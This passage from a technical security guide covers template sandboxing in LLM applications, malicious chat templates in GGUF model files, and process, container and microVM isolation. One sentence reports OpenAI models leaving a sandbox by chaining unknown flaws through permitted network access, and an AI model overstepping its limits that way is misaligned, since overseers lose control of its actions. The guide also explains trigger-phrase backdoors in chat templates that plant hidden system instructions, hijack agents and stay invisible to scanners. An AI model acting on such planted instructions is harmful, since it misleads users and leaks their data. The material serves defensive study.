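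This quiet period is weak evidence that the sandbox is now complete. It had lasted 15 months by June 2026, and an earlier gap of more than five and a half years, between the second and third repairs, still ended with a new repair. Meanwhile, researchers were still finding escapes from similar engines. Mondoo, a security company, describes one in Jinjava, a Java engine for Jinja-style templates (CVE-2026-25526). Jinjava's `for` tag read objects' properties without applying the sandbox's restrictions, and a JSON converter could create objects of types that weren't on the allowlist.

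### The limits that the documentation admits

Jinja's sandbox documentation warns that the sandbox alone doesn't provide perfect security. A small template can produce a huge amount of text and use a lot of processor time and memory. The sandbox limits `range` to 100,000 items, but a template can still put one loop of that length inside another. That makes 10 billion steps, which would take nearly 17 minutes even at ten million steps a second. The sandbox has no time limit, so the process that renders the template needs external limits on time and memory.

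Arithmetic can also consume resources, because the sandbox doesn't check operators by default. Raising one large number to the power of another can occupy the processor for a long time. A developer can intercept chosen operators, and the documentation shows how to disable the power operator, but this doesn't stop repetition or loops from consuming resources.

The sandbox also has no control over what happens to the finished text. Jinja2 doesn't parse JavaScript, so an application that puts the text in a web page has to treat it as user input. The same applies when the text goes into a prompt, because a template's author can write instructions to the model without using any template syntax.

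### Why the objects matter as much as the environment

The sandbox permits any method with an ordinary name, even one that is dangerous in a particular application. If the support desk passes a template an order object from its database library, that object may have a `delete` method and may link to the customer, and through the customer to their other orders. None of these names begins with an underscore, so a template could follow the links or delete the order without escaping the sandbox. The dictionary in the rendering example above contains only two plain values, which give a template no path to other records.

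Web frameworks can give templates objects that the developer did not choose. Flask, a Python framework, gives its templates a `config` object that normally contains the key used to sign login cookies. A template can read that key with an ordinary lookup, so switching to Jinja2's sandboxed environment class would not protect the key if `config` remained available.

ERPNext's contract templates could query the database through a function that the developers had supplied. Frappe, the framework beneath ERPNext, also gave its supposedly safe templates a function that could write files. CryptoCat's *Guest Stored XSS and Safe-Jinja File Write to RCE in Frappe* describes how an attacker could start without an account, store a script in a name that Frappe saved, and use the file-writing function to run code on the server. Frappe's developers responded in part by restricting where the function could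 write. A stricter Jinja2 sandbox would not have helped, because the function did what its developers had intended.

Jinja2 lets developers mark individual methods as unsafe, but this is a denylist, which they have to update whenever they add an unsafe method. Passing each template a new dictionary works better, because methods later added to the application's objects won't appear in it. The dictionary should contain only text, numbers, lists and other dictionaries, and only information that the template's author may see.

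### Who writes the prompt template?

LangChain offers three formats for prompt templates: Jinja2, Mustache and "f-string". Mustache is a small language with placeholders and repeated sections but no general expressions. Despite its name, the "f-string" format uses Python's ordinary string formatter, the one Ronacher warned about.

GitLab's *CVE-2025-65106* (2025) dates LangChain's advisory to 20 November 2025 and gives a severity score of 8.2. The attacker had to control the template text, so applications that only let users supply values for a fixed template were not affected. OSV's *PYSEC-2026-1518* (2026), which reproduces the advisory, explains that a hostile template could read the attributes of the objects it received. If the application passed in chat messages as objects, the template could follow their attributes to environment variables, but it could find little if the application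 passed in only text.

LangChain's maintainers identified a clear vulnerability only in the f-string format, which looks the simplest of the three. Their code didn't check that each placeholder was a plain name, so a placeholder could contain a chain of attributes. But their own example works only if the application also supplies a value whose name is that whole chain. An application with a fixed set of variables would normally have rejected the template, so fewer applications were probably exposed than the score suggests.

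They repaired the three formats differently:

- f-string templates now accept only plain variable names.
- Mustache templates can read dictionaries, lists and tuples (fixed lists), but no attributes of other objects.
- Jinja2 templates lost access to all attributes and methods, but only for a while. The restriction broke legitimate templates, and the maintainers removed it in version 1.1.3.

Version 1.0.7 contained the strict environment for LangChain's Jinja2 format, but later versions have the ordinary sandbox again, so the version number can mislead developers who rely on the format. The maintainers say that Jinja2 is for trusted templates only. That is reasonable, but developers whose applications accept templates from users need to know about it.

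The f-string repair was incomplete. OSV's *GHSA-926x-3r5x-gfhw* (2026) describes a second flaw, CVE-2026-40087, published in April 2026 with a severity score of 5.3. Two template classes, one for dictionaries and one for images, did not apply the new check. The check also missed placeholders nested inside formatting instructions, such as those that set the number of decimal places. LangChain fixed both problems in versions 0.3.84 and 1.2.28. The maintainers point out that applications with user-written templates often supply only simple values, while those that pass in complex objects usually don't let users write the templates. Adding a template editor to an existing product could easily combine user-written templates with complex objects.

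Giskard, an open-source tool for testing language-model applications, rendered Jinja2 templates in its `ConformityCheck` without a sandbox. CIRCL lists the flaw as CVE-2026-40320, from April 2026. The template is part of a test, so it comes from whoever supplied the test. That is harmless when developers write their own tests, but a team that runs someone else's test suite would also run that person's templates.

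### Choosing a way to render templates

Some applications don't need templates. LangChain's maintainers note that a chatbot can often build its messages directly in code, so users can edit only the words. If users need to edit a template, the developer can choose between plain substitution, a template language without logic, sandboxed Jinja2 and rendering in a separate process.

Plain substitution replaces each placeholder with a value and does nothing else. Python's `string.Template` works this way, while `format` looks similar but reads attributes:

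```python
from string import Template

Template("Dear $name.title").substitute(name="Ada")
# Result: Dear Ada.title

"Dear {name.title}".format(name="Ada")
# Result: Dear <built-in method title of str object at 0x...>
```

The second result is useless but harmless. It shows that the dot in the template triggered a Python attribute lookup, which an attacker needs when the value is an object with attributes worth exploiting.

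| Method | Reasons to choose it | Drawbacks | Suitable use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain substitution | There are no expressions to evaluate, and users can learn it in a minute | No loops or conditions | Greetings, notifications and most prompts |
| A language without logic, such as Mustache | It can repeat a section for each item in a list | Some implementations read attributes of objects, as LangChain's did | Order summaries, and prompts that list documents |
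| Sandboxed Jinja2 | It supports loops, conditions and filters, and existing templates keep working | Past escapes, no limits on time or memory, and full access to whatever objects it receives | Reports written by a company's own staff |
| Sandboxed Jinja2 in a separate process | An escape doesn't reach the application's memory, and the process can have its own limits | More to build and run, and a process with the application's rights gives little protection | Jinja2 templates from customers or strangers |

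If the application sends data to a separate process as JSON, the conversion also removes dangerous objects without anyone having to find them, because JSON can represent text, numbers, lists and dictionaries but not methods. The process should still use the immutable sandbox, which adds almost no overhead and forces an attacker to find one more flaw.

The support desk's administrators may ask to edit the reply emails that currently use a constant template. If they only want to change the wording around a customer's name and ticket number, plain substitution is enough, and Jinja2 would add unnecessary risk. If they want a list of recent tickets, Mustache can produce it from a list of dictionaries. Jinja2 becomes reasonable when they need conditions and calculations that neither can express, but their templates should then run in a separate process because the administrators work for several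 companies.

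## Chat templates in downloaded model files

Downloadable chat models usually come with a template, so a team that never lets users write templates may still run templates written by strangers. Two widely used programs for running models evaluated these templates in Jinja2's ordinary environment, so a model file could run code on the server. Both programs now have fixes. But even a template that stays inside a sandbox can do harm by changing the text the model reads.

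### Why a model file contains a program

A language model receives a conversation as one continuous text. During training it learns to recognise markers that show where each message begins and ends and who wrote it. Different model families use different markers, and the wrong ones make a model perform worse or fail. Publishers therefore supply a chat template with the right ones. A very simple one could look like this, with BEGIN and END standing in for a model's real markers:

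```jinja
{% for message in messages %}
BEGIN {{ message.role }}
{{ message.content }}
END
{% endfor %}
```

Real templates also have to describe the tools a model may call, insert their results and handle images. NobodyWho's *What's in a GGUF, besides the weights* says the template for Google's Gemma 4 is about 250 lines long. It adds that any application for such models has to include an interpreter for the template language.

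GGUF stores the template in the same file as the model. The format was designed for the machine-learning library GGML, whose specification requires one file to contain everything needed to load a model. The file begins with a short header, followed by named metadata fields and then the weights. The template is ordinary text in a field called `tokenizer.chat_template`. A file can also hold several templates, such as a separate one for tool calls. llama.cpp's *convert : support models with multiple chat templates (#6588)* puts the extra ones in fields whose names also begin with `tokenizer.chat_template`.

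Anyone can edit these fields without changing the weights, and the person who uploads a GGUF file is often not the model's publisher. Publishers usually release full-precision weights, and volunteers make quantised versions, which store the weights less precisely so that the model fits on smaller machines.

An application normally sends the server a list of messages. The server renders the template with that list and gives the resulting text to the model, so the template runs on every request, before the model reads anything. The template engine determines what a hostile template can access. According to NobodyWho, Hugging Face's Transformers library uses the Python version of Jinja2, while llama.cpp, a program for running models on ordinary computers, has its own implementation. Templates in llama.cpp cannot access Python objects.

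### The same mistake in 2024 and 2026

llama-cpp-python is a library that lets Python programs use llama.cpp. It rendered chat templates in Python, and OSV's *GHSA-56xg-wfcc-g829* (2024) traces how a template from a file came to run:

1. A program created a `Llama` object from a model file, and the object's constructor read the file's metadata.
2. If the program had not chosen a chat format itself, the constructor tried to recognise a familiar one from the metadata.
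3. If that failed, the constructor compiled the file's own template in Jinja2's ordinary `Environment`.
4. The first chat request rendered the template, and any code that it reached ran with the rights of the host process.

The flaw, CVE-2024-34359, has a severity score of 9.6. The reporter made a malicious file by using a hex editor to overwrite the template in an ordinary Qwen model. Recognising familiar formats gave little protection, because an attacker could write an unfamiliar template. However, a program that specified its own chat format never used the template in the file.

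Two years later, the researcher Stuart Beck found the same mistake in SGLang, a server for language models. The flaw, CVE-2026-5760, was in the reranking endpoint, which sorts documents by their relevance to a query. CERT/CC traces it to a function that set up Jinja2 without a sandbox. The template in a malicious model file had to contain a phrase associated with Qwen3's reranking models, which made SGLang choose the vulnerable code. The attacker's code ran only when a request to `/v1/rerank` rendered the template, but another user's ordinary search would also trigger it, so the attacker did not have to send the request.

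| | llama-cpp-python | SGLang |
|---|---|---|
| Flaw | CVE-2024-34359 | CVE-2026-5760 |
| What loaded the template | The constructor of the `Llama` class | The server, when it loaded the model |
| What rendered it | The first chat request | A request to the reranking endpoint |
| Affected versions | 0.2.30 to 0.2.71 | Before 0.5.11 |
| Fixed in | 0.2.72 | 0.5.11 |

Both programs had good reason to evaluate the template, because the model depends on it. Passing outside text to the template as data would not have helped, because the template itself came from outside. Their mistake was to use Jinja2's unrestricted environment. A chat template mainly needs to loop over messages and join text, which it can do in the immutable sandbox that CERT/CC recommended.

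The severity score for SGLang is slightly misleading. *CVE-2026-5760* (CVE Program, 2026) records 9.8, which assumes that an attack needs no action by anyone except the attacker. The assessment of llama-cpp-python took the victim's action into account, but in both cases somebody has to load the attacker's file. An outsider could not have used this flaw against an SGLang server that ran only models with harmless templates, even if the server was open to the internet.

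GitLab's *CVE-2025-61620* (2025) describes a flaw in vLLM, another model server, that let callers send their own chat template with a request and use up the server's processor time or memory, which the sandbox doesn't limit. The Hacker News groups this flaw with the other two cases, but it was a different problem. When listing evaluators, a team should therefore check whether its server accepts templates from callers as well as from model files.

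### Which release of SGLang has the fix

When CERT/CC published its note on 20 April 2026, it had received no reply or patch from SGLang's maintainers. The note still included that statement after CERT/CC revised it on 27 April. On 29 April, the CVE Program added a link to a proposed change to SGLang's code, and Wiz's *CVE-2026-5760* reports that the change was accepted the same day.

SGLang (2026) lists the fix in its release notes for version 0.5.11, dated 5 May, but anyone who relied on CERT/CC's note alone would still think that no patch existed. SGLang credits the change to an account called `ccullen-cert`. Christopher Cullen wrote the CERT/CC note, so CERT/CC probably supplied the patch itself.

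Version 0.5.11 is only a minimum. Wiz also lists five other SGLang flaws published on 30 July, two with scores of 9.8, and shows no fix for any of them. That list may be out of date, as CERT/CC's note is. Several later releases had come out by the end of October, and an operator should check their notes for each flaw.

### A template that adds hidden instructions

Even a sandboxed template still writes the text that the model reads. Fogel, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Inference-Time Backdoors via Chat Templates*, tested what an attacker could do with that ability alone. They added fewer than ten lines to ordinary templates and left the weights unchanged. The new lines looked for a trigger phrase in the user's latest message:

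- Trigger phrase present: prompt = hidden instruction + normal prompt
- Trigger phrase absent: prompt = normal prompt

The template put the hidden instruction in the system message, before any text from the real operator. Models treat this part of the prompt as coming from the operator. A filter that checks users' messages for suspicious instructions would miss the hidden one, because the template adds it later. The template used only ordinary conditions and text, so a fully patched and sandboxed server would render it without an error.

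Fogel and colleagues tested 18 models from seven families, with 1 billion to 72 billion parameters. They asked each model 500 factual questions under four conditions, using the original or altered template with or without the trigger phrase "please answer precisely". The hidden instruction was to give plausible wrong answers.

With both the altered template and the trigger, average accuracy fell from 90% to 15%. Llama-3.1-70B got one question in 500 right, while Qwen3-4B got 68% right. The wrong answers were fluent and confident. One model said that the capital of Australia was Sydney and that Nikola Tesla arrived in the United States in 1881, not 1884.

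In the conditions without an attack, accuracy varied by less than two percentage points on average. This is because the altered template produces exactly the same prompt as the original when the trigger phrase is absent. Testing a downloaded model on a standard set of questions therefore can't reveal the alteration unless the questions contain that phrase.

A second set of tests made models insert a link chosen by the attacker. They did so in 90% of triggered answers when the link was visible and 81% when it was hidden in an HTML comment. The researchers' summary gives success rates above 80%, but the average for links in encoded form was 67%. No model produced the link without both the altered template and the trigger.

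Fogel and colleagues ran three of the models on four inference engines (llama.cpp, Ollama, vLLM and SGLang), and the results barely changed. Any engine that implements chat templates correctly has to support the conditions that the attack uses, so changing engines doesn't prevent the attack, although it may remove the danger of code execution.

### Agents that act on the instructions

A model that can use tools may act on a hidden instruction as well as repeat it. Fogel and colleagues tested three models on AgentDojo and Agent Security Bench, two collections of tasks for measuring attacks on agents, in 3,868 total episodes. An attack counted as successful if the agent carried out the attacker's goal, for instance by using a tool the attacker had supplied.

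| Model | AgentDojo, triggered | Agent Security Bench, original template | Agent Security Bench, triggered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-8B | 61% | 2% | 83% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 69% | 17% | 34% |
| Qwen3-8B | 19% | 6% | 16% |

Without the trigger, no model carried out the attacker's goal in more than 0.8% of AgentDojo episodes. The researchers conclude that the attack hijacks agents reliably, which fits Mistral-8B but is too strong for Qwen3-8B. They attribute Qwen's lower figures to its reasoning before acting. In 46% of the failed attacks on Qwen in AgentDojo, the model focused on the user's task and ignored the hidden instruction. In another 28% it reached its text limit before acting, and it rarely refused. An operator can't count on such failures as a defence, because a better-worded instruction or a higher text limit could remove them.

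The benchmarks' own defences against prompt injection did little to stop the attack. They mostly mark or surround external text so that the model will distrust it, and the hidden instruction was not in that text. One defence lowered the attack's success rate against Mistral-8B from 83% to 36%, but the agent then completed none of its legitimate tasks.

In a separate demonstration, the trigger was the words "Card Number" and "CVV" on a checkout page, so the user didn't have to type anything unusual. In all four triggered trials, a shopping agent sent the customer's invented card details to the researchers' server and then completed the purchase normally. Four trials can't establish a success rate, but they show that an attacker can choose a trigger that will appear in the victim's ordinary work.

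### What the hub's scanners check

Fogel and colleagues uploaded altered models to Hugging Face, the largest site for sharing open models, and its security scanners did not flag them. The scanners check for malware, data formats that run code when loaded, and known problems in model files, and a template with an added condition is none of these. The researchers later removed the models.

They had reported the problem in June 2025. Hugging Face decided that it was not a vulnerability in its platform but said it would consider the issue in future versions. LM Studio, which makes a desktop program for running models, replied that users are responsible for reviewing and trusting the models they download. Neither company had committed to a fix when the paper appeared, so for now whoever installs a model has to check it.

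### 1.8 million files and 3,130 templates

Reading the templates is more practical than it may seem from the number of files, because many files share the same template. As of April 2026, Fogel and colleagues counted over 1.8 million GGUF files on Hugging Face but only 3,130 distinct chat templates, an average of about 575 files per template.

Reviewers can use hashes to take advantage of this repetition. A hash is a short fingerprint computed from a text, and with a function such as SHA-256, changing even one character produces a different hash. A reviewer can read each distinct template once, record its hash, and skip any other template with the same hash. At ten minutes per template, one person could review all 3,130 in about 13 working weeks. A hub could do this for everybody. A single company uses far fewer models and might finish in an afternoon.

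Hodgkinson's *Trust at Inference Time* describes a survey of chat templates in GGUF files by the software company Splunk. In January 2026 he collected the metadata of about 156,000 models, downloading only the first 20 MB or so of each file. After removing duplicates and irrelevant entries, he had roughly 50 templates worth inspecting and found nothing malicious in them. Fogel's *From Discovery to Large-Scale Validation* (2026) dates the first publication of the technique to July 2025, so attackers had known about it for six months by then. The result is reassuring about the models on Hugging Face at that time, but it does not cover files uploaded since.

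How often a template occurs doesn't show whether it is safe. A popular uploader could spread a bad template across many files, and a rare template may only contain a useful correction, so someone still has to read each template before approving its hash.

### Checking a model file before using it

The following procedure suits a team that downloads a GGUF file for use on its own server:

1. Compare every template in the file with the one in the original publisher's repository, and read each line that differs.
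2. Record the hash of each approved template, and make deployment fail if a hash changes.
3. Where possible, make the server use the team's own copy of the approved template instead of the one in the file.
4. Render the template in Jinja2's immutable sandbox if the server uses Python, and reject templates sent with requests.
5. Run the server in isolation from the application's files and keys, in case the sandbox fails.

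The comparison has to use the templates' source text, where the condition added by a backdoor is visible. A popular alternative, used by the PyPI tool *ggufdoctor*, is to render both templates with sample conversations and compare the results. This is a good way to find accidental faults, but a backdoored template produces the same output as the original until someone supplies the trigger. Fogel and colleagues have published a small tool that extracts the templates from two GGUF files, compares their hashes and displays the differing lines.

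A suspicious addition to a template typically checks the user's message for particular words and, if it finds them, adds text to the system message. Long encoded strings are also worth checking, because an attacker can encode the trigger words to hide them from a scanner.

Comparing templates will also turn up harmless changes. A September 2026 survey of 400 popular GGUF repositories, reported on PyPI, found an original template to compare with for only 185. Of those, 26 produced a different prompt from the original in at least one sample conversation. Most of the differences concerned tool calls, and one was in a file from Qwen's own developers. Fogel and colleagues consider line-by-line comparison impractical across a whole hub, because organisations often edit templates for good reasons. That objection is much weaker for a team with five models to check.

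The remaining 215 repositories are harder to deal with because many named no original model, or one that no longer existed. The team can read the whole template in a file like that, but it would usually do better to choose a file whose origin it can trace.

Recording the hashes takes only a few lines of Python. This example includes any additional named templates:

```python
import hashlib
from gguf import GGUFReader

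main = "tokenizer.chat_template"
for key, field in GGUFReader("model.gguf").fields.items():
    if key == main or key.startswith(main + "."):
        text = field.contents()
        print(key, hashlib.sha256(text.encode("utf-8")).hexdigest())
```

The team should also record a hash of the whole file, since the template's hash doesn't cover the weights. When an uploader releases a new quantised version, the file's hash will change, but if the template's hash is the same, nobody has to read the template again.

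Overriding the template gives more protection than comparing it, because the downloaded one then never runs. According to llama.cpp's *Add Jinja template support (#11016)*, the program uses the template in the model's metadata by default, but an operator can supply another with `--chat-template`. Someone may forget that option when moving the server to a new machine, so putting the approved template into a new copy of the model file is more durable. Debian documents a tool that does this and can also delete unwanted metadata fields. Comparing the downloaded template is still worthwhile, because an uploader who planted instructions in it may also have tampered with the weights.

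After an override, the team should test a conversation with tool calls, because the uploader may have changed the template to work around a fault in the engine. The team should also confirm which template the server uses. According to PyPI, when Ollama imports a model, it by default replaces a template that closely resembles one on its own list. The approved hash would then be for a template that the server does not use.

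## Choosing a boundary outside the application process

Most of the escapes described so far began with an object that led out of the sandbox. Running the code in a separate process removes its access to the application's objects. How much that helps depends on what the new process is allowed to do and what it contains.

### The case for a separate process

The support desk's report builder runs Python from a model that has read customers' tickets. Moving that Python into its own process protects the application well if four conditions hold:

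1. The new process has separate memory. The processor and the operating system translate each process's memory addresses separately, so the code can't follow a reference from its own objects to the application's.
2. It has a narrow way out. To open a file, send data or start a program, the code has to ask the operating system's kernel, using a fixed list of requests known as system calls.
3. The kernel enforces its permissions. It checks each request against rights that the code can't rewrite, even if the code controls everything in its own process.
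4. It contains no secrets. The application sends it one company's tickets and keeps the passwords.

An attacker can then take over the entire Python interpreter and still have only one company's tickets. To get further, they need a second flaw, either in the kernel or in how the application handles the finished report.

Cohen and Fogel recommend moving the boundary outside the application process because it would then depend on the kernel, which they call finite and stable after decades of hardening, instead of a language specification that keeps growing. This overstates the kernel's stability. In *AI Code Sandboxes*, Andronchik and Lokhmakov (2026) counted about 3,500 published flaws in the Linux kernel over two years. A better reason is that an operator can have Linux block all but a few dozen system calls for a process, whereas ordinary JavaScript can't run without objects and prototypes.

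### What a plain child process lacks

A developer can start a child process with one line of code, but by default the child runs under the same user account as the application. It then falls short on all four conditions to some degree:

| Condition | What a plain child process provides |
|---|---|
| Separate memory | Usually, but Linux may let one process inspect another of the same user through its debugging interface, depending on the system's settings |
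| A narrow way out | No: the child can make nearly every system call that its parent can |
| Permissions enforced by the kernel | The kernel enforces them, but they are the parent's permissions, including its files and network |
| No secrets | No: the child inherits the parent's environment variables and can read the same key files |

Even if a child process's own environment variables are cleared, it can normally read those its parent started with, because Linux allows this between processes of the same user. n8n's internal mode for Python relied on a child process of this kind. Running the child under a separate user account prevents this and also stops it from reading files that only the application's account may read.

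### Eight options

The table lists the main options roughly from weakest to strongest. The start-up times are order-of-magnitude estimates for a small program, so a team should measure them on its own servers.

| Option | Shared with the host | What an attacker must achieve | Start-up | Running cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worker thread | The whole host process | Nothing further: the code already has the host's rights | About 10 ms | A few megabytes |
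| V8 isolate | The host process, but not its JavaScript heap | Corrupt V8's memory, or obtain a host object through the bridge | A few ms | A few megabytes |
| WebAssembly runtime | The host process, but not the module's own memory | Exploit the compiler, or misuse a function that the host supplies | Under 1 ms after compilation | Low, but Python needs a whole interpreter inside |
| Restricted process | The kernel, through permitted system calls | Exploit the kernel through one of those calls | Tens of ms | Memory for another language runtime, and copying of data |
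| Container | The kernel | Exploit the kernel or the program that sets up containers | Hundreds of ms | Little more than a process, plus images to update |
| gVisor | The kernel, behind a substitute kernel | Usually take over the substitute, then exploit the real one | Hundreds of ms | Slower system calls |
| MicroVM | The hardware, and the host code that runs virtual machines and their networks | Exploit that host code from inside the guest | 100 ms to a second | Memory for a guest kernel, and a server that supports virtualisation |
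| Hosted service | Nothing on the operator's own servers | Break the provider's boundary, or attack through returned data and supplied credentials | A network trip plus the provider's own start-up | Usage fees, and data leaves the premises |

### Boundaries that stay inside the host process

A worker thread doesn't isolate untrusted code, because code in a Node thread can normally load the file system module and open any file the application can. vm2's maintainers nevertheless list worker threads beside child processes in a table of alternatives with "true process or hardware-level isolation". Worker threads are mainly useful against endless loops, because the main thread can stop them. It can also limit their heap.

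*Fakeium* (Moreno, Vallina-Rodriguez and Tapiador, 2024) used V8 isolates, through the library isolated-vm, to run suspicious JavaScript for analysis. Each program got its own heap and JavaScript's standard objects, but none of Node's functions for reaching files or the network. The library also lets the host limit memory and time. Compared with analysing the source without running it, the tool added about 70 ms and 1.5 MiB per program on average. That includes recording what the program did, so a bare isolate should add less.

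An isolate still shares the host process's address space, so a memory error in V8 can expose the application. V8's developers expect such errors, partly because its compilers sometimes remove needed safety checks. To limit the damage, they added a heap sandbox that keeps most JavaScript objects in a reserved region of memory, where references are offsets from the region's start instead of full addresses. References to anything outside go through a protected table. An attacker who corrupts an object can access only that region, unless V8's trusted code mishandles a corrupted value.

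In *Empirical Security Analysis of Software-based Fault Isolation through Controlled Fault Injection*, Bars, Schloegel and Bernhard (2025) looked for such mistakes by altering values as trusted code read them from the region. They found 19 security bugs. An attacker must gain control of the region's memory before using any of them, but that control may be all the attacker needs if the application's keys are JavaScript strings in the same region. Compile settings determine whether a Node build includes the heap sandbox.

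Cohen and Fogel list V8 isolates among the ways to make the host process physically unreachable, but an isolate alone can't do that. isolated-vm, which elttam recommended for Flowise, is also "in maintenance mode" and requires manual V8 updates, according to vm2's maintainers. A team that adopts it has to follow V8's security fixes and should expect little new development. It is a good inner layer in a separate process, but a poor choice as the only barrier between untrusted code and stored keys.

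WebAssembly confines a module to its own memory, but host functions that grant too much access can defeat this confinement, as Pyodide on Node showed. The compiler is the other weak point, because the module's limits depend largely on the machine code the compiler produces.

### Processes and containers that share a kernel

A restricted process has its own user account, a short list of permitted system calls and usually no network access. A container also gives the code a separate view of the file system, the network and other processes, but the code still makes system calls directly to the host's kernel. A kernel flaw that ordinary programs can trigger may therefore let code escape from either.

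The order in the table assumes typical settings. Docker's default rules unconditionally allow 361 system calls, according to Andronchik and Lokhmakov's check of a May 2026 release. A process limited to a few dozen calls may be safer than a default container, but a language runtime such as Node needs many calls just to start.

### gVisor and microVMs

gVisor puts a substitute kernel, written in the Go language, between the code and the host. When the code opens a file, gVisor handles the request and asks the real kernel only for the operations it needs. Andronchik and Lokhmakov found that gVisor's own process could make 84 different system calls. An attacker who takes it over still has to get past the host's kernel using those calls.

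A microVM has its own complete kernel, and the processor helps isolate it from the host. A small program on the host, such as Amazon's Firecracker, provides its virtual disk and network card. Firecracker's process can make only 55 different system calls.

vm2's maintainers describe containers and virtual machines alike as slow. That is fair next to a function call, but Amazon designed Firecracker to start a guest in about an eighth of a second, which hardly matters when a model has already taken several seconds to write the code.

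Vercel, a hosting company, runs customers' code in a container inside a Firecracker microVM. IT Brief New Zealand reports that Vercel treats only the microVM as the security boundary and assumes an attacker may fully control both the container and the guest's kernel. Vercel's firewall runs on the host, where code in the guest can't switch it off. The firewall can also add credentials to outgoing requests, so code in the guest can use a service without holding the credentials itself.

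### Hosted services

A hosted service moves the risk of an escape to another company's servers. The strength of the isolation depends on the provider's engine and on how the provider divides customers among sandboxes, which a buyer often can't inspect. The buyer also pays fees, faces the same privacy concerns as with Flowise, and depends on the provider to install fixes. A hosted service is probably still an improvement for a team without anyone to maintain Linux hosts.

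### Five products compared

Andronchik and Lokhmakov tested five products for running AI-generated code, all on the same Linux server with default settings. They ran 28 probes inside each product. Each probe read some system information, such as the processor's name or a disk's serial number, and counted as a leak if the result matched the host's. An attacker can use leaks to identify the host's hardware and kernel, but a leak is not an escape.

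The researchers also tried 14 kernel features and device interfaces that past exploits had used, and counted how many the code could reach.

| Product | Boundary | Leaks, out of 28 | Risky features reached, out of 14 |
|---|---|---|---|
| e2b | MicroVM (Firecracker) | 0 | 7 |
| microsandbox | MicroVM (libkrun) | 0 | 11 |
| arrakis | MicroVM (Cloud Hypervisor) | 1 | 12 |
| gVisor | Substitute kernel | 2 | 5 |
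| daytona | Container (runc) | 10 | 11 |

The difference between arrakis and gVisor means little. arrakis revealed the processor's name because of a default that an operator can change, and gVisor revealed the machine's model name and total memory because it doesn't yet imitate two system files. Most of daytona's leaks, such as the kernel version and disk serial numbers, occur because it shares the host's kernel. One of daytona's ten results changed between runs on the same machine.

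The last column gives microsandbox and daytona the same score, but a successful exploit would have different consequences in each. In daytona it would attack the host's kernel, while in microsandbox it would normally give the attacker only the guest's kernel, and they would still have to escape the virtual machine. An additional problem with arrakis is that it exposes a working interface for creating virtual machines inside the guest, which lets an attacker reach more of the host's virtualisation code.

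daytona is also a weaker container than most. It starts its containers in Docker's privileged mode, which turns off Docker's default filter on system calls. Of seven common protections that the researchers checked, an operator can't add five without changing daytona's source code.

The study assumes one operator running untrusted code on their own servers and explicitly excludes isolation between customers. The results are therefore useful to a company that runs its own agents, but only partly useful to the support desk, which has to keep several companies' tickets separate.

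### Old flaws and older versions

Andronchik and Lokhmakov also searched for published flaws in the five underlying engines between May 2024 and May 2026:

| Engine | Published flaws | Flaws that could cross the boundary | Version in the product that uses it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Firecracker | 2 | 2 | Unchanged for 399 days in self-hosted e2b; not public in hosted e2b |
| libkrun | 0 | 0 | Up to date |
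| Cloud Hypervisor | 2 | 1 | Unchanged for at least 471 days in arrakis |
| gVisor | 3 | 0 | Up to date |
| runc | 4 | 4 | Up to date in daytona's default installation |

libkrun's zero is weak evidence of safety, and the researchers left it out of their ranking. They found no sign that its developers use fuzzing, which means feeding a program large numbers of unusual inputs to expose errors. Only gVisor and the Linux kernel had continuous fuzzing with public results. gVisor's three flaws may therefore reflect more searching than libkrun's zero.

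Engine developers nearly always released a fix on the day they announced a flaw, but they normally delay the announcement until the fix is ready, so this doesn't show how quickly they work. gVisor's developers released four recent fixes 165 to 458 days before the flaws became public, so anyone who installed new versions promptly already had the fixes by then.

The longer delays came from the products. In May 2026, arrakis was 12 releases behind on Cloud Hypervisor and lacked the fix for a memory error that could lead to a full escape. The default Firecracker version in self-hosted e2b had lacked a fix for a serious flaw for at least 44 days. Both projects may have updated since. An up-to-date gVisor may well be safer than a microVM with a known vulnerability, so buyers should ask which engine version a product runs and who updates it.

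### Two compiler flaws in Wasmtime

Stronger boundaries fail too, and several did in October 2026. Wasmtime, a WebAssembly runtime that developers can build into other programs, had two critical flaws. The Hacker News' *Two Critical Wasmtime Flaws Could Let Malicious WebAssembly Modules Escape Sandboxes* (2026) reports that both were in Cranelift, Wasmtime's default compiler, and that the maintainers rated each 9.9.

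To exploit either flaw, an attacker must get Wasmtime to compile their own module. Services that run customers' modules face the greatest risk. CVE-2026-115893 affects only ARM64 processors. CVE-2026-115889 affects all processors, but only in releases before version 43, and the maintainers fixed it in 36.0.19. An operator should run 36.0.19, 48.0.7, 49.0.4, or version 50 or later. Other release lines received no fix.

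ARM64 servers patched in April against an earlier Cranelift escape were still vulnerable to the newer one. The compiler had at least three sandbox escapes in about six months. The maintainers reported no attacks and didn't specify what an attacker could reach, which depends on the program that embeds Wasmtime. If that program holds customers' keys, the arrangement has much the same weakness as vm2.

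### The kernel flaw behind Vercel's bounty

Vercel invited researchers to break out of its sandboxes between 18 August and 1 September 2026. Firerun's *Vercel Puts $1M on the Line to Prove Its Sandbox Holds* (2026) reports a $1 million pool, with $25,000 to $50,000 for a critical finding. Vercel required researchers to demonstrate a break and refused to pay for flaws found only by analysing code.

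Vercel's chief executive, Guillermo Rauch, confirmed a successful report on 3 October. He called it a flaw in KVM, the part of the Linux kernel that runs virtual machines, and promised a write-up, according to Firerun's *Vercel Confirms a KVM Zero-Day Found by Its Sandbox Bounty* (2026). Yibelo's write-up, *PwnEscape*, instead traces the flaw, CVE-2026-99999, to Linux's networking code. The host's kernel checked a packet from the guest and then altered it using values the guest had supplied. The microVM's memory and processor isolation worked as designed, but the host still had to process the guest's network traffic.

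The Hacker News' *Critical PwnEscape Linux Kernel Vulnerability Lets Guest VMs Read Host Memory* (2026) reports that on Vercel's live service, each packet Yibelo sent from a guest could bring back about 32 bytes of the host's memory, and the guest could keep sending packets. On his own machines, two packets crashed a host with every sandbox on it, and the same flaw eventually gave him full control of a host. In November, Yibelo followed with an escape to full control of a host running Firecracker, described in *Firecracker VM Escape*. Vercel said that no report in the challenge had shown anyone reading a customer's files or secrets.

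The kernel's maintainers rated the flaw 9.3. An attacker must already be able to run code in a guest, but a sandbox service is designed to let its customers do that. The repair adds a check in five places in the kernel, and its author calls it "a defence in depth measure" that leaves a fuller check for later. Operators have to install the repair on the host, because updating Firecracker or the guest's image won't help.

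Sandboxed code can also escape through network access, even if the virtual machine has no flaws. Firerun describes how OpenAI's models left a sandbox in July by using network access that the sandbox permitted and chaining eight or nine previously unknown flaws in an internal package server. Any service that sandboxed code may contact is therefore part of the boundary.

### What Zapier's sandboxes shared

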